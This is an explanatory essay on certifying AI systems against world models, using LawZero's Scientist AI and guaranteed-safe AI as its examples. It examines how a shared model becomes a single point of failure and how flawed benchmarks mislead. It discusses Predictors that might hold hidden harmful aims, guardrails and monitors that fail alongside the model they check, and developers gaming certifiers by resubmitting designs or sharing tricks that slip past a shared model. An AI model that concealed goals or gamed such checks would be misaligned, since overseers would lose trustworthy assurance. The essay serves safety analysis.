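# When one AI world model is used to certify many AI systems: shared errors, single points of failure and the case for several providers

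## How a world model supports a safety certificate

A safety certificate for an AI system is a statement that the system meets a safety requirement, usually with an upper bound on the probability of harm. Regulators already demand rigorous evidence of safety for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Testing alone seldom provides such evidence for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper proposes deriving the certificate from a world model instead, which is a mathematical or learned description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings.

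A good world model would be expensive to build, and its owner could then use it to check many AI systems. Most certificates in a country could therefore conceivably depend on the same model one day, and an error in that model could affect all of them. No such certification regime is known to exist, so any judgement about how one would behave, or whether several competing models would do better, has to rest on the safety proposals and on evidence from neighbouring fields.

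### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their family of approaches guaranteed-safe AI. It has three components, and the example of an AI that schedules power stations on an electricity grid shows what each contributes. Every hour the AI sets which stations run and how much each one produces, and a bad schedule can overload a transmission line and black out a city. The researchers list power grids among the infrastructure that such methods could secure, but they do not work through an example, so the figures below are only illustrative.

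The world model describes the grid, including how fast stations can raise their output, how lines heat up under load and how demand changes with the weather. It is used to predict what would happen if the scheduler issued a given schedule. It need not be complete. A model for predicting blackouts needs line capacities but can ignore most of what else happens in the cities the grid supplies.

The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. For the grid, it might require that the yearly probability of a blackout affecting more than 100,000 customers stay below 1 in 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues want such limits to express society's own risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation; a world model cannot supply them. Checking whether the scheduler meets the limit does require a world model, because only a model of the world can connect its schedule to a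 blackout. Without one, a checker can only compare the scheduler's inputs with its outputs, for example to confirm that it never orders a station to run above its rated capacity.

The third component, the verifier, takes the scheduler, the specification and the world model and produces the guarantee. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the scheduler meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and weaker still is an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where even a finite run measures how much of the space of possible situations remains uncovered. People can rely on a formal proof without following it, because a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough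 to check it.

All of this holds only relative to the world model. Suppose the model overstates how much power one line can carry on a very hot day. The verifier may correctly prove that the scheduler never overloads the line in the model, but the real line may still fail on such a day. That is a false clearance, a certificate for an unsafe system. The opposite error, a false refusal, denies a certificate to a safe system.

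According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly schedules and an ε of 1 in 100,000, this guaranteed probability is 99.98% over a day but about 91.6% over a year, which has 8,760 steps. To meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 per year by this formula alone, ε would have to be no more than about 1 in 8.8 million. The formula gives a lower bound, since many errors in the model would do no damage. The proof does not establish ε, however, so its value must be justified separately.

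Partly for this reason, the authors recommend short horizons and monitoring. A certificate could run for a limited period, after which the scheduler must pass verification again. Meanwhile, a monitor would check for signs that the world model is inaccurate, such as line temperatures that differ from its predictions. If it found any, control would pass to a trustworthy backup, because a grid's scheduler, like the controller of a moving car, can't safely be switched off without a replacement.

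Such a monitor can only watch for the failure of assumptions that someone has written down. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that current world models predict well but often leave out the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints on which an assurance case depends. She also distinguishes correlation from intervention. A model may have learned that poor visibility is associated with collisions, yet be unable to show how safety changes when visibility deteriorates. For the grid, the equivalent would be a model that associates heatwaves with blackouts but cannot reliably predict what would have happened under a different schedule.

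### Levels of world model

World models differ a good deal in how far we can trust them. Dalrymple and colleagues rate them from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would bring if its builders succeeded. The grid examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from their paper.

| Level | World model | Example for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions lie implicit in the training data and in the system's implementation | A scheduler with a good record on past data |
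| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that outputs future grid states without reasons anyone can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | A learned range of theories about the grid, compared with engineers' published models |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A causal model that power engineers have examined in every part |
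| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Equations for lines and generators, with a proof that ties them to basic physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A limit on the scheduler's commands that holds whatever the grid does |

One system can mix levels. The equations for a transmission line might reach Level 4, but nobody can model the behaviour of several million electricity customers that rigorously. For such domains, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that engineers will have to use machine learning to build the model. One method is approximate Bayesian induction, in which a neural network learns from data how probable each of many competing theories is. They cite Bengio's work as the fuller account of this approach and put it at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the model passes additional checks. A learned Scientist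 AI model would therefore start at Level 2.

Critics may object that the world is too complex for any such model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty, and that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, this would show that accurate modelling is possible. They add that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world which may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The last reply is fair, because explicit assumptions are easier to challenge. But they can still be wrong, and when many certificates depend on the same assumptions, it matters a great deal who challenges them and how soon.

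### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025, leads the effort to build an AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this Scientist AI and divides it into a world model, which generates causal theories from observations, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. Each theory is weighted by its posterior probability, which is proportional to how well the theory accounts for the data multiplied by a prior that favours short theories. Ten additional bits of description cut the prior by a factor of 1,024. The answer to a question is the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. If two theories fit a power grid's records equally well and only one predicts a blackout, the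 answer still gives the blackout some probability, but averaging cannot reveal a hazard that every theory omits.

The design has since become more precise. In LawZero's formal safety paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build everything around a Predictor, Q. It works on statements in natural language that are either true or false. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns an estimate of the probability that y is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 as its example, with an output of 0.05. The target of training is the posterior

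P_n = P_0( · | D_n),

where P_0 is the prior, i.e., the probabilities before any data, and D_n is a dataset of n examples. P_n is thus what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would conclude from that starting point and that data. Q is a neural network that approximates it.

Two features of the training process are meant to keep the Predictor's answers honest. First, developers would record most text as someone's claim and use the form of plain fact only for measurements, proofs, executed computations and hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate. For example, they would record a utility's statement that its lines can withstand the summer heat as "the utility claimed this", and the Predictor would weigh it against the temperature readings. Second, consequence invariance forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers on the world,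 so training would not reward a version of Q for slanting its forecasts to bring about a particular outcome.

Ordinary, auditable code surrounds the Predictor and includes a guardrail that can withhold an answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success. In response to a further query, it estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause a designated harm, so the system returns a symbol for "no prediction". The same test can apply to any candidate action.

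The guardrail's exact rule matters for certification because it limits how much an output raises the risk of harm, rather than the total risk. Bengio and colleagues compare the harm expected from releasing an output with the harm expected from abstaining, in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The guardrail blocks the output if the difference exceeds a threshold α. Suppose α is 1 and abstaining means that the grid falls back on a backup schedule. On a calm day, a schedule that raises the blackout risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 gives a difference of about 2.3, so the guardrail blocks it. On a stormy day, a schedule that raises the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 gives a difference of about 0.7, so the guardrail allows it, although it carries twenty times the risk of the blocked one. That may be sensible for a guardrail, which can only choose between acting and abstaining, but a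 regulator who wants an absolute cap on harm would have to add one.

Bengio and colleagues describe a Scientist AI that guards a second system. This is the nearest thing to using the Predictor's estimates to certify somebody else's AI. The Scientist AI considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. They envisage running this check on the system's general policy before deployment and on every action during operation.

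The proposals could be extended to a safety certificate with little change, but this is an inference, and LawZero has not announced such a plan. In one version, a verifier would run the scheduler through a very large set of grid conditions, query the Predictor about each resulting schedule, and combine the answers into a bound. In another, the certificate would cover the scheduler together with its guardrail. If the guardrail allowed only hourly schedules with a predicted blackout risk of at most 1 in 10 million, the predicted risks over a year would add up to less than 1 in 1,000, excluding the hours when the backup is in charge. In both versions, any errors in the Predictor would carry over to the bound. Bengio and colleagues also require the guarding AI to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, which suggests that few organisations could supply one for the most advanced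 systems.

The newer design is also harder to place at Level 2, which requires theories that people can extract and test. In the 2026 version, much of the world model is implicit in the Predictor's network. A separate component, the Explainer, generates explanatory statements, and the Predictor can either average over them or answer directly without them. A certifier who used only the direct answers would arguably be working with something closer to the black-box simulator of Level 1.

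### What LawZero's safety paper covers

The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues concerns the chance that training produces a Predictor with harmful aims of its own. They call a Predictor dangerous if its deployment behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of some harmful event above a safety threshold. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands according to training loss, a measure of how far each one departs from the posterior. At every step of training, the probability of having obtained a dangerous Predictor is at most

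C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training has had its effect, and C_bad is the factor by which training can enlarge that share. As a made-up example, if 1 in a billion Predictors were dangerous in the worst band and training enlarged that share a thousandfold, the bound would be 1 in a million. The paper argues that both quantities are small. R_shell should be small because a Predictor that set out to cause a difficult harm would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries, and such patterns should be very rare among random networks. C_bad should be small because consequence invariance removes the signal that could lead training towards those patterns. The argument is plausible, but it depends on its premises. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), acknowledges this,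 calling the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and not an absolute guarantee, and says that the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

The theorem's guarantee is relative to the posterior P_n and not to the truth, which Bengio and colleagues denote P*. For certification, this limit matters at least as much as the guarantee itself. More computing power brings Q closer to P_n but does not bring P_n closer to P*. If the dataset holds no record of how a new type of solar inverter reacts to a sudden voltage dip, the Predictor could match P_n perfectly, without any deceit, and still approve a schedule that leads to a blackout. Bengio and colleagues write that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

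The paper also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The theorem covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, not an ordinary misjudgement about one transmission line. This is a reasonable limit for a paper about hidden goals, but a certification authority would see it differently, because an honest certifier that is mistaken issues the same false clearance as a deceptive one, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often that would happen. The paper also leaves out deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, and the possibility that someone engineers the prior or the data so that the posterior itself leads to harm, which is a concern about the provider more than the machine.

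Finally, the guarantee covers only a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work whether the safety properties hold when several Predictors interact. Adding up the bounds for three separately trained Predictors would limit the chance that any of them is dangerous on its own, but it would not cover their effects on each other, e.g., where one Predictor's forecast for the grid depends on which schedules another is about to clear.

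The Scientist AI is also unfinished. In March 2026, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) described the work as under way, with much still to do, and said that LawZero was evaluating each component at increasing scales. The safety paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no complete algorithm for it. A year earlier, Bengio and colleagues had noted that researchers had tried the underlying inference methods only on theories in particular domains, short enough for networks much smaller than those of frontier AI. As a stopgap, they planned to fine-tune an existing language model into a guardrail, with weaker assurances. Money is now less of an obstacle. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It has since secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German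 governments for researchers and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. A certification regime built on the Scientist AI would be a further step, and for now is only a possibility.

### One provider or several

Suppose that the technology works and that thirty regional grids each run an AI scheduler that needs a certificate. A provider is an organisation that builds, maintains and supplies a world model for certification. There are three ways to arrange the checking.

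**Monoculture** means that all thirty certificates rely on one provider's world model, even if the schedulers come from thirty different developers.

Under **divided provision**, three providers might each check ten of the grids. A flaw in one provider's model then affects ten certificates instead of thirty. But each grid still relies on a single model to avoid clearing an unsafe scheduler, just as it would under monoculture.

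Under **overlapping provision**, all three providers check every scheduler. This roughly triples the checking and requires a rule for when the models give different results. If all three providers must clear a scheduler, a single false refusal keeps a safe one off the grid. If two are enough, an unsafe scheduler can go into service even though the third provider correctly refused it.

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI in Dalrymple and colleagues allows each of these arrangements, since the world model can be a single model, a set of models or a distribution over them. Cost favours the first. They see it as an advantage of their approach that much of the expense comes at the start, after which each new system is cheaper to verify, and a regulator that has already approved one model will find it hard to justify paying for a second and a third. Overlap is attractive because of a calculation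 that the same paper borrows from safety engineering. If two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two world models that each wrongly clear 1 unsafe scheduler in 1,000 would therefore both clear the same one only once in a million, provided their errors are independent.

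## How one error reaches many certificates

Independence is hard to achieve, but electricity planners have often assumed it. To decide how much generating capacity a region needs, they estimate how often each generator breaks down and then combine the estimates. Murphy, Sowell and Apt point out in *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events* that most of these calculations assume generators fail independently, with the same probability all year round. They studied 23 years of records for 1,845 generators in PJM, the largest electricity market in the United States, and found that the probability of failure varied with temperature for every type of generator. Diesel and gas generators are most sensitive to cold, and nuclear ones to heat. One cold night can therefore stop many generators at once, an event to which the standard calculation assigns almost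 no probability. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, likewise finds that current planning methods tend to understate the probability of disruptions that affect several units at once.

### A missing link in the grid model

Suppose the world model used to certify the thirty schedulers has a similar gap. It accurately predicts how often electricity demand is extreme and how often gas runs short, but treats the two as unrelated. In reality, severe cold causes both, because households turn up their heating while gas wells freeze.

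In a made-up example, each winter has a 1 in 50 chance of extreme demand and a 1 in 50 chance of a serious gas shortage, and a large blackout requires both. The model treats the two as independent, so it calculates a 1 in 2,500 chance of a blackout each year, well within the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the same cold spells cause both, the real chance is close to 1 in 50, about twenty times the limit.

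Something close to this happened in Texas in February 2021. The US federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids (NERC) investigated it together. According to their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South*, generators without enough protection against cold failed in large numbers, and gas production fell when homes and power stations needed more gas. Fuel shortages affected 357 gas-fired generators in three grid regions. In ERCOT, the Texas grid, an average of 34,000 megawatts was out of service for more than two days, nearly half of the grid's record winter demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages.

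The shortage of electricity also deepened the shortage of gas. FERC (2021) attributes 21.5% of the fall in gas production to power losses at wells and other gas facilities, whether from rolling blackouts or downed lines.

The same gap could enter AI certificates, although they played no part in these events. One certified system might schedule a region's power stations and rely on gas for winter peaks. Another might plan maintenance and take a coal-fired station out of service in February on the assumption that gas can cover for it. A third might control a pipeline and treat the electricity for its compressors as always available. A fourth might calculate how much backup fuel a water company's pumps need. (In 2021 the city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.) Even if four developers wrote these systems without sharing any code, and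 the verifier made no mistake about any of them, all four certificates could be false, and the same cold week would reveal the error in each.

A model trained on operating records might do better than one that engineers wrote by hand. The 2021 event was the fourth in ten years in which cold weather threatened the reliability of the US grid, so there was evidence to learn from. But some of the records were misleading. FERC found that 81% of the freeze-related outages occurred at temperatures above the generators' stated design limits. A model that accepted those limits as facts would have predicted that the generators would keep running. LawZero's proposal to record such statements as claims would allow for the possibility that the limits were wrong, but the Predictor would still need some evidence that they were.

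### The term that better proofs cannot shrink

The chance of harm from a certified system has an upper bound with two parts:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(model wrong).

Here "right" means right about everything that matters for the safety specification, since every model is wrong about something. Harm can occur either while the model is right or while it is wrong. The probability of the first case is at most the first term, and the probability of the second is at most the probability that the model is wrong. Adding these two limits gives the bound. The true risk may be well below it.

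A verifier bounds only the first term, the probability of harm in the model. If it proves that a scheduler causes a blackout with probability at most 1 in 10 million in the model, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the total is about 1 in 1,000. A proof a thousand times stronger would leave that total almost unchanged. For a Scientist AI, the second term, the chance that the model is wrong, would include any gap between its posterior and the truth, which LawZero's theorems leave open.

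The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ assumes a chance of error at each step, so it describes an omission poorly. The model lacks the link between cold and gas in every hour of the year, so the chance of this error does not grow as the hours pass. But a long run of uneventful hours is also weak evidence that the model is complete. For example, accurate predictions all summer would give the certifier almost no evidence about how the model will perform in February.

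Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. For the grid, a cautious modeller who did not know how demand and gas supply were related could refuse to assume they were independent. The chance of both events cannot exceed the chance of either one, so the cautious bound is 1 in 50 and the scheduler fails certification. This is safe, but it would also reject schedulers in regions where demand and gas supply are unrelated. It also works only if the modeller notices that independence is an assumption.

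Each certificate rests on a proof about a different system, but all the proofs rely on the same world model. An error in that model can invalidate many certificates at once, so their chances of being wrong are not independent.

### A hundred certificates

Suppose a certification regime covers 100 systems, each with a 1% chance of a false clearance. The expected number of false clearances is 100 × 0.01 = 1 regardless of how the errors are related, but the relationship affects how they cluster. The table compares three cases: every system's error is independent, five independent models certify 20 systems each, and one model certifies all 100. In the last two cases, a model's error affects all the systems it certifies or none of them.

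| | Independent errors | Five models, 20 systems each | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of false clearances | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 13 million | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance of all 100 | practically zero | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Variance | 0.99 | 19.8 | 99 |

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false clearance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so a regulator should expect isolated failures and can plan for them. With one shared model, there is a 99% chance of no false clearances and a 1% chance that all 100 systems are falsely cleared. A regulator could not tell from a long record without accidents whether the shared model was sound or had an omission that circumstances had not yet exposed.

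Most real cases would lie in between. For N systems with the same chance p of false clearance, the variance of the number of failures is

Var = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r],

where r is the average correlation between the failures of two systems. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The part outside the square brackets is the variance for independent failures. Each system also forms a pair with N − 1 others, and the correlation in those pairs supplies the rest. Even a small r matters, because there are so many pairs. With 100 systems and an r of 0.1, the variance is 10.8, about eleven times the figure for independent errors. Certifying more systems does not make the effect go away, since the number of pairs grows faster than the number of systems.

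Using one model to certify every system does not by itself raise r to 1. An omission about gas in cold weather does no harm to a grid that runs on hydropower in a mild climate. Exposure also varied in February 2021, when fuel shortages affected 55% of the gas-fired generators in ERCOT, 40% in the southern part of the neighbouring MISO region and 74% in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), according to FERC and NERC. With several models, r still stays above the level in the table if their builders share data and assumptions, so the extent to which separately built models share errors has to be measured.

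The variance alone also doesn't determine how likely the worst case is. Suppose that ten independent models certify ten systems each. The average correlation is then about 0.09, the variance is 9.9, and the chance that all 100 systems fail is 1 in 10²⁰. Suppose instead that errors are independent except for one hidden cause, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,100 and makes every system fail at once. The variance is the same. A regulator who had measured only the average correlation between pairs of systems could not tell these two cases apart, although all 100 systems are far more likely to fail together in the second.

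### When clustering matters

Whether clustering is bad depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. Harm often grows faster than the number of failures. If one regional grid fails, its neighbours can send it power and repair crews, unless they have failed too. Suppose that harm is proportional to the square of the number of failures, so that ten simultaneous blackouts are a hundred times as bad as one. The expected harm is then about 2 units with independent errors, 21 with five models and 100 with one. To be equally safe by this measure, a single shared model would have to err about a fifth as often as each of the five.

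If harm is proportional to the number of failures, all three cases are equally bad on average. Harm might be roughly proportional for a hundred systems that each control the heating in one building, where every accident is local and an insurer could spread the losses. People may still dislike having all the accidents in the same year, but that is a preference about when the same amount of harm happens.

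For some systems, such as an AI able to help someone create a pandemic, a single failure would be catastrophic. Only the chance of at least one failure matters for these systems, and by that measure the ranking of the arrangements reverses. The chance is 1% with one shared model, 4.9% with five models and 63% if each system's errors are independent. Five models carry more risk than one because dividing the systems among five providers creates five opportunities for a fatal mistake. These figures would change if more than one provider checked each system.

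In intermediate cases, the better choice depends on the size of the groups. If society can cope with up to 20 failures but not 21, dividing the systems among five models helps a great deal, because two models would have to fail. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single shared model failing. If society can cope with only ten failures, the failure of any one of the five models is too much, and the shared model is safer again. Dividing the systems is therefore most useful when each provider's share is small enough for society to survive its failure.

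These comparisons assume that each model would be equally accurate with one provider or five. But five providers might each have less money and data than a single provider would, or might each work harder because of the competition, and either would change the 1%.

### Safeguards that fail together

Shared errors can also defeat several protections around the same system. Suppose the scheduler and its backup controller each have a certified failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If their failures are independent, they fail together 1 time in 100 million.

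But both certificates rest on the same model of the grid. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this model contains an error that makes both the scheduler and the backup fail. The chance of a joint failure is then about 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times the apparent figure. It is also higher than the figure on either certificate, because neither certificate accounts for the model error. With the scheduler alone, the risk was about 1.1 in 1,000, so the backup removes only about a tenth of it. A third safeguard certified with the same model would remove almost none of the remaining risk.

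A cruder safeguard may reduce the risk much more if it does not depend on the model. Suppose the operator keeps oil on site, tests every winter whether its generators can burn it, and finds that this fails 1 time in 100. That failure rate is a hundred times the rate certified for the backup controller, but if the oil supply's failures are independent of the model error, the combined risk still falls to about 1 in 90,000.

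Backup fuel was not always reliable in 2021. FERC and NERC report that 14 generating units in ERCOT tried to switch to another fuel, usually from gas to oil. Three could not switch, and nine later had outages related to the new fuel. The causes included fouled fuel pumps, a failed valve and equipment that had never run on the alternative fuel. The same cold front hit SPP, but 37 of the 38 units that tried to switch there succeeded. Some operators looked for a second gas supplier when the first fell short, but most found no extra gas to buy because the same shortage affected the whole region.

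A guardrail that checks each action during operation also gives no independent protection if its predictions come from the same model used for the certificate. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of what happens when a guardrail's predictions are wrong. They had language models carry out digital office tasks while a predictor assessed proposed actions and a gate blocked those that looked risky, sending them back for revision. They then deliberately altered the predictions.

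For one of these agents, Qwen3.5-27B, the guardrail with normal predictions raised the score for staying within safety boundaries from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100 and left task completion at about 82. When the researchers inverted the predictions, the safety score rose further, to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7, so the agent was safer mainly because it did very little. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text also improved the safety score slightly, but lowered task completion by about ten points. A regulator who looked only at safety scores might therefore mistake a badly wrong predictor for a good one. On a grid, the difference would soon be obvious, because blocking all of a scheduler's plans also causes blackouts.

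False reassurance is closer to the cold-weather case, but there is less evidence for it. In one recorded run, an agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without further checks. In the same study, several predictors detected far fewer risky steps when they had to predict beyond the next action. This happened even where their overall accuracy held up, because most steps are harmless and a prediction of "safe" is usually correct. Zhao and colleagues tested guardrails on individual agents and did not study certificates or multiple systems that share a predictor. Their inverted predictions were also a much cruder error than a missing link between cold weather and gas, which would leave the model accurate on nearly every ordinary day.

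### Selection and gaming

So far this section has treated the certified systems as a fixed set, but developers choose which designs to submit and can try again after a refusal. Suppose 2% of designs are unsafe, and the certifier's model clears every safe design and 5% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100,000 designs, 98,000 safe and 100 unsafe ones pass, so about 0.1% of cleared systems are unsafe.

Now suppose developers can submit each design up to ten times. After each refusal, the developer changes something that leaves the hazard in place, and each new version has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. About 800 of the 2,000 unsafe designs now pass, and 0.8% of cleared systems are unsafe. That is eight times the share with one attempt per design, even though the model is just as accurate as before.

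The figure rises in this calculation because the model's judgments of the ten versions are treated as independent. If the model judged all ten versions alike, further attempts would leave the figure at 0.1%. Real revisions would fall between these extremes.

Selection can favour designs that the model wrongly passes even when every developer acts in good faith. A developer who generates many schedulers and keeps the cheapest one that passes will tend to choose one whose risk the model underestimates, because the model misses the risk that comes with the savings. A scheduler that relies on gas in February costs less than one that keeps other stations ready, and in the flawed model the two appear equally safe. If the certifier measured the 5% miss rate on a random sample of unsafe designs, it would therefore understate the rate among the unsafe designs that developers actually submit.

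A shared model also makes a successful variant reusable. At 5% per attempt, it takes 20 attempts on average to get an unsafe design through. If thirty developers face the same model, one of them can make those 20 attempts and the others can copy the result, as long as the trick works for their grids. They would need about 600 attempts between them if they faced thirty independent models, and about 100 if there were five. Sharing a model therefore gives people a reason to search for its flaws, sell what they find, and keep it from the provider. But a provider who learns of the trick can protect everyone by correcting the model once.

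Kleinberg and Raghavan published a formal model in 2020 in which people divide their effort between real improvement and gaming. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, explain its logic with job applicants. Gaming one metric raises an applicant's score on that metric a lot and does nothing for other scores, while real improvement raises every score by a smaller amount. Gaming is therefore most effective when there is only one evaluation. If, hypothetically, gaming adds 10 points to one score and real improvement adds 3 points to every score, an applicant facing a single evaluator gains 10 points from gaming and only 3 from real improvement.

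Adding evaluators does not automatically solve the problem because, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, an applicant might still do best by choosing one firm and gaming its algorithm. The same would apply to a developer under divided provision, who needs only one provider's approval and still gains 10 points by gaming that provider's model. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining the algorithms into one that gives each applicant the average score. With five algorithms, gaming one of them adds only 2 points to the average, while real improvement still adds 3. Averaging would therefore make real improvement the better choice in this example, but only because the trick works on just one of the five. If the same trick fooled four of them, gaming would add 8 points. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the effect of a monoculture on gaming depends on the setting and is not a compelling argument against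 monoculture.

In certification, the argument is stronger against relying on a single model that developers can query freely than against relying on a single certifier that combines several models. It is weaker where hazards are easy to inspect after deployment, because a developer who games the model risks being caught.

### Shared yardsticks that erred

AI developers already share yardsticks for measuring what their models can do, and two important ones turned out to be wrong in 2026.

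METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gives the models about 230 tasks and fits a curve for each model to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). This error raised the time horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

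One mistake in the analysis affected measurements of AI models from several competing companies. It also distorted the comparison between them, overstating the abilities of stronger models and understating those of weaker ones, which would have made progress look somewhat faster than it was. Checking one company's results against another's could not have exposed the error, because all the results came from the same procedure. METR could, however, correct all of them together, and it published the details.

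A correction of 20% is modest compared with the remaining uncertainty. METR says the confidence intervals often span a factor of two in either direction, mainly because the results depend on which tasks happen to be in the collection. Under the corrected method, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but this fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. A better record can also produce a shorter horizon under this method. When the analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line earlier. In January, one of the original work's main authors had already warned in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

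The other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model passes a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem. Developers across the industry adopted it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, most often tests that rejected correct solutions because of details the problem had never mentioned. The audit covered only difficult problems, so this rate does not apply to the whole set, but those flawed problems alone make up about 16% of it.

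There were also errors in the opposite direction. OpenAI tested models from three companies and found that all of them could reproduce the original solutions or exact details of some problems, which means their training data had included those problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. Such a pass resembles a false clearance, since it does not show the ability the test was supposed to measure. No one needed to cheat for this to happen, because the problems came from public code that many developers use for training.

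Neither yardstick certifies safety, and neither source reports harm from the errors. But the errors still matter for safety decisions, because OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities relies partly on tracking progress in software engineering, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

That later publication also covers the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended after the first audit. The pass rate of leading models on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After a similar audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The new benchmark had never been a fully independent check on the old one,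 because both took their tasks from the change histories of software projects, where descriptions, code and tests do not always match.

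## What research on algorithmic monoculture shows, and what carries over to certification

Most research on what happens when many decision-makers use one model is about hiring, where employers often screen applicants with software from the same few vendors. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms built from the same parts, and polyculture for cases where they use different ones. None of this work deals with safety certificates, so any lesson for certification is an inference. Several of the best-known results also depend on features of hiring that certification lacks.

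### A better ranking that leaves both firms worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) ask whether a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms but that neither can observe. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, with errors independent of the other firm's, or it can use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

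In a small example of how this can go wrong, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. Staff rank the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

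| | The other firm uses its staff | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

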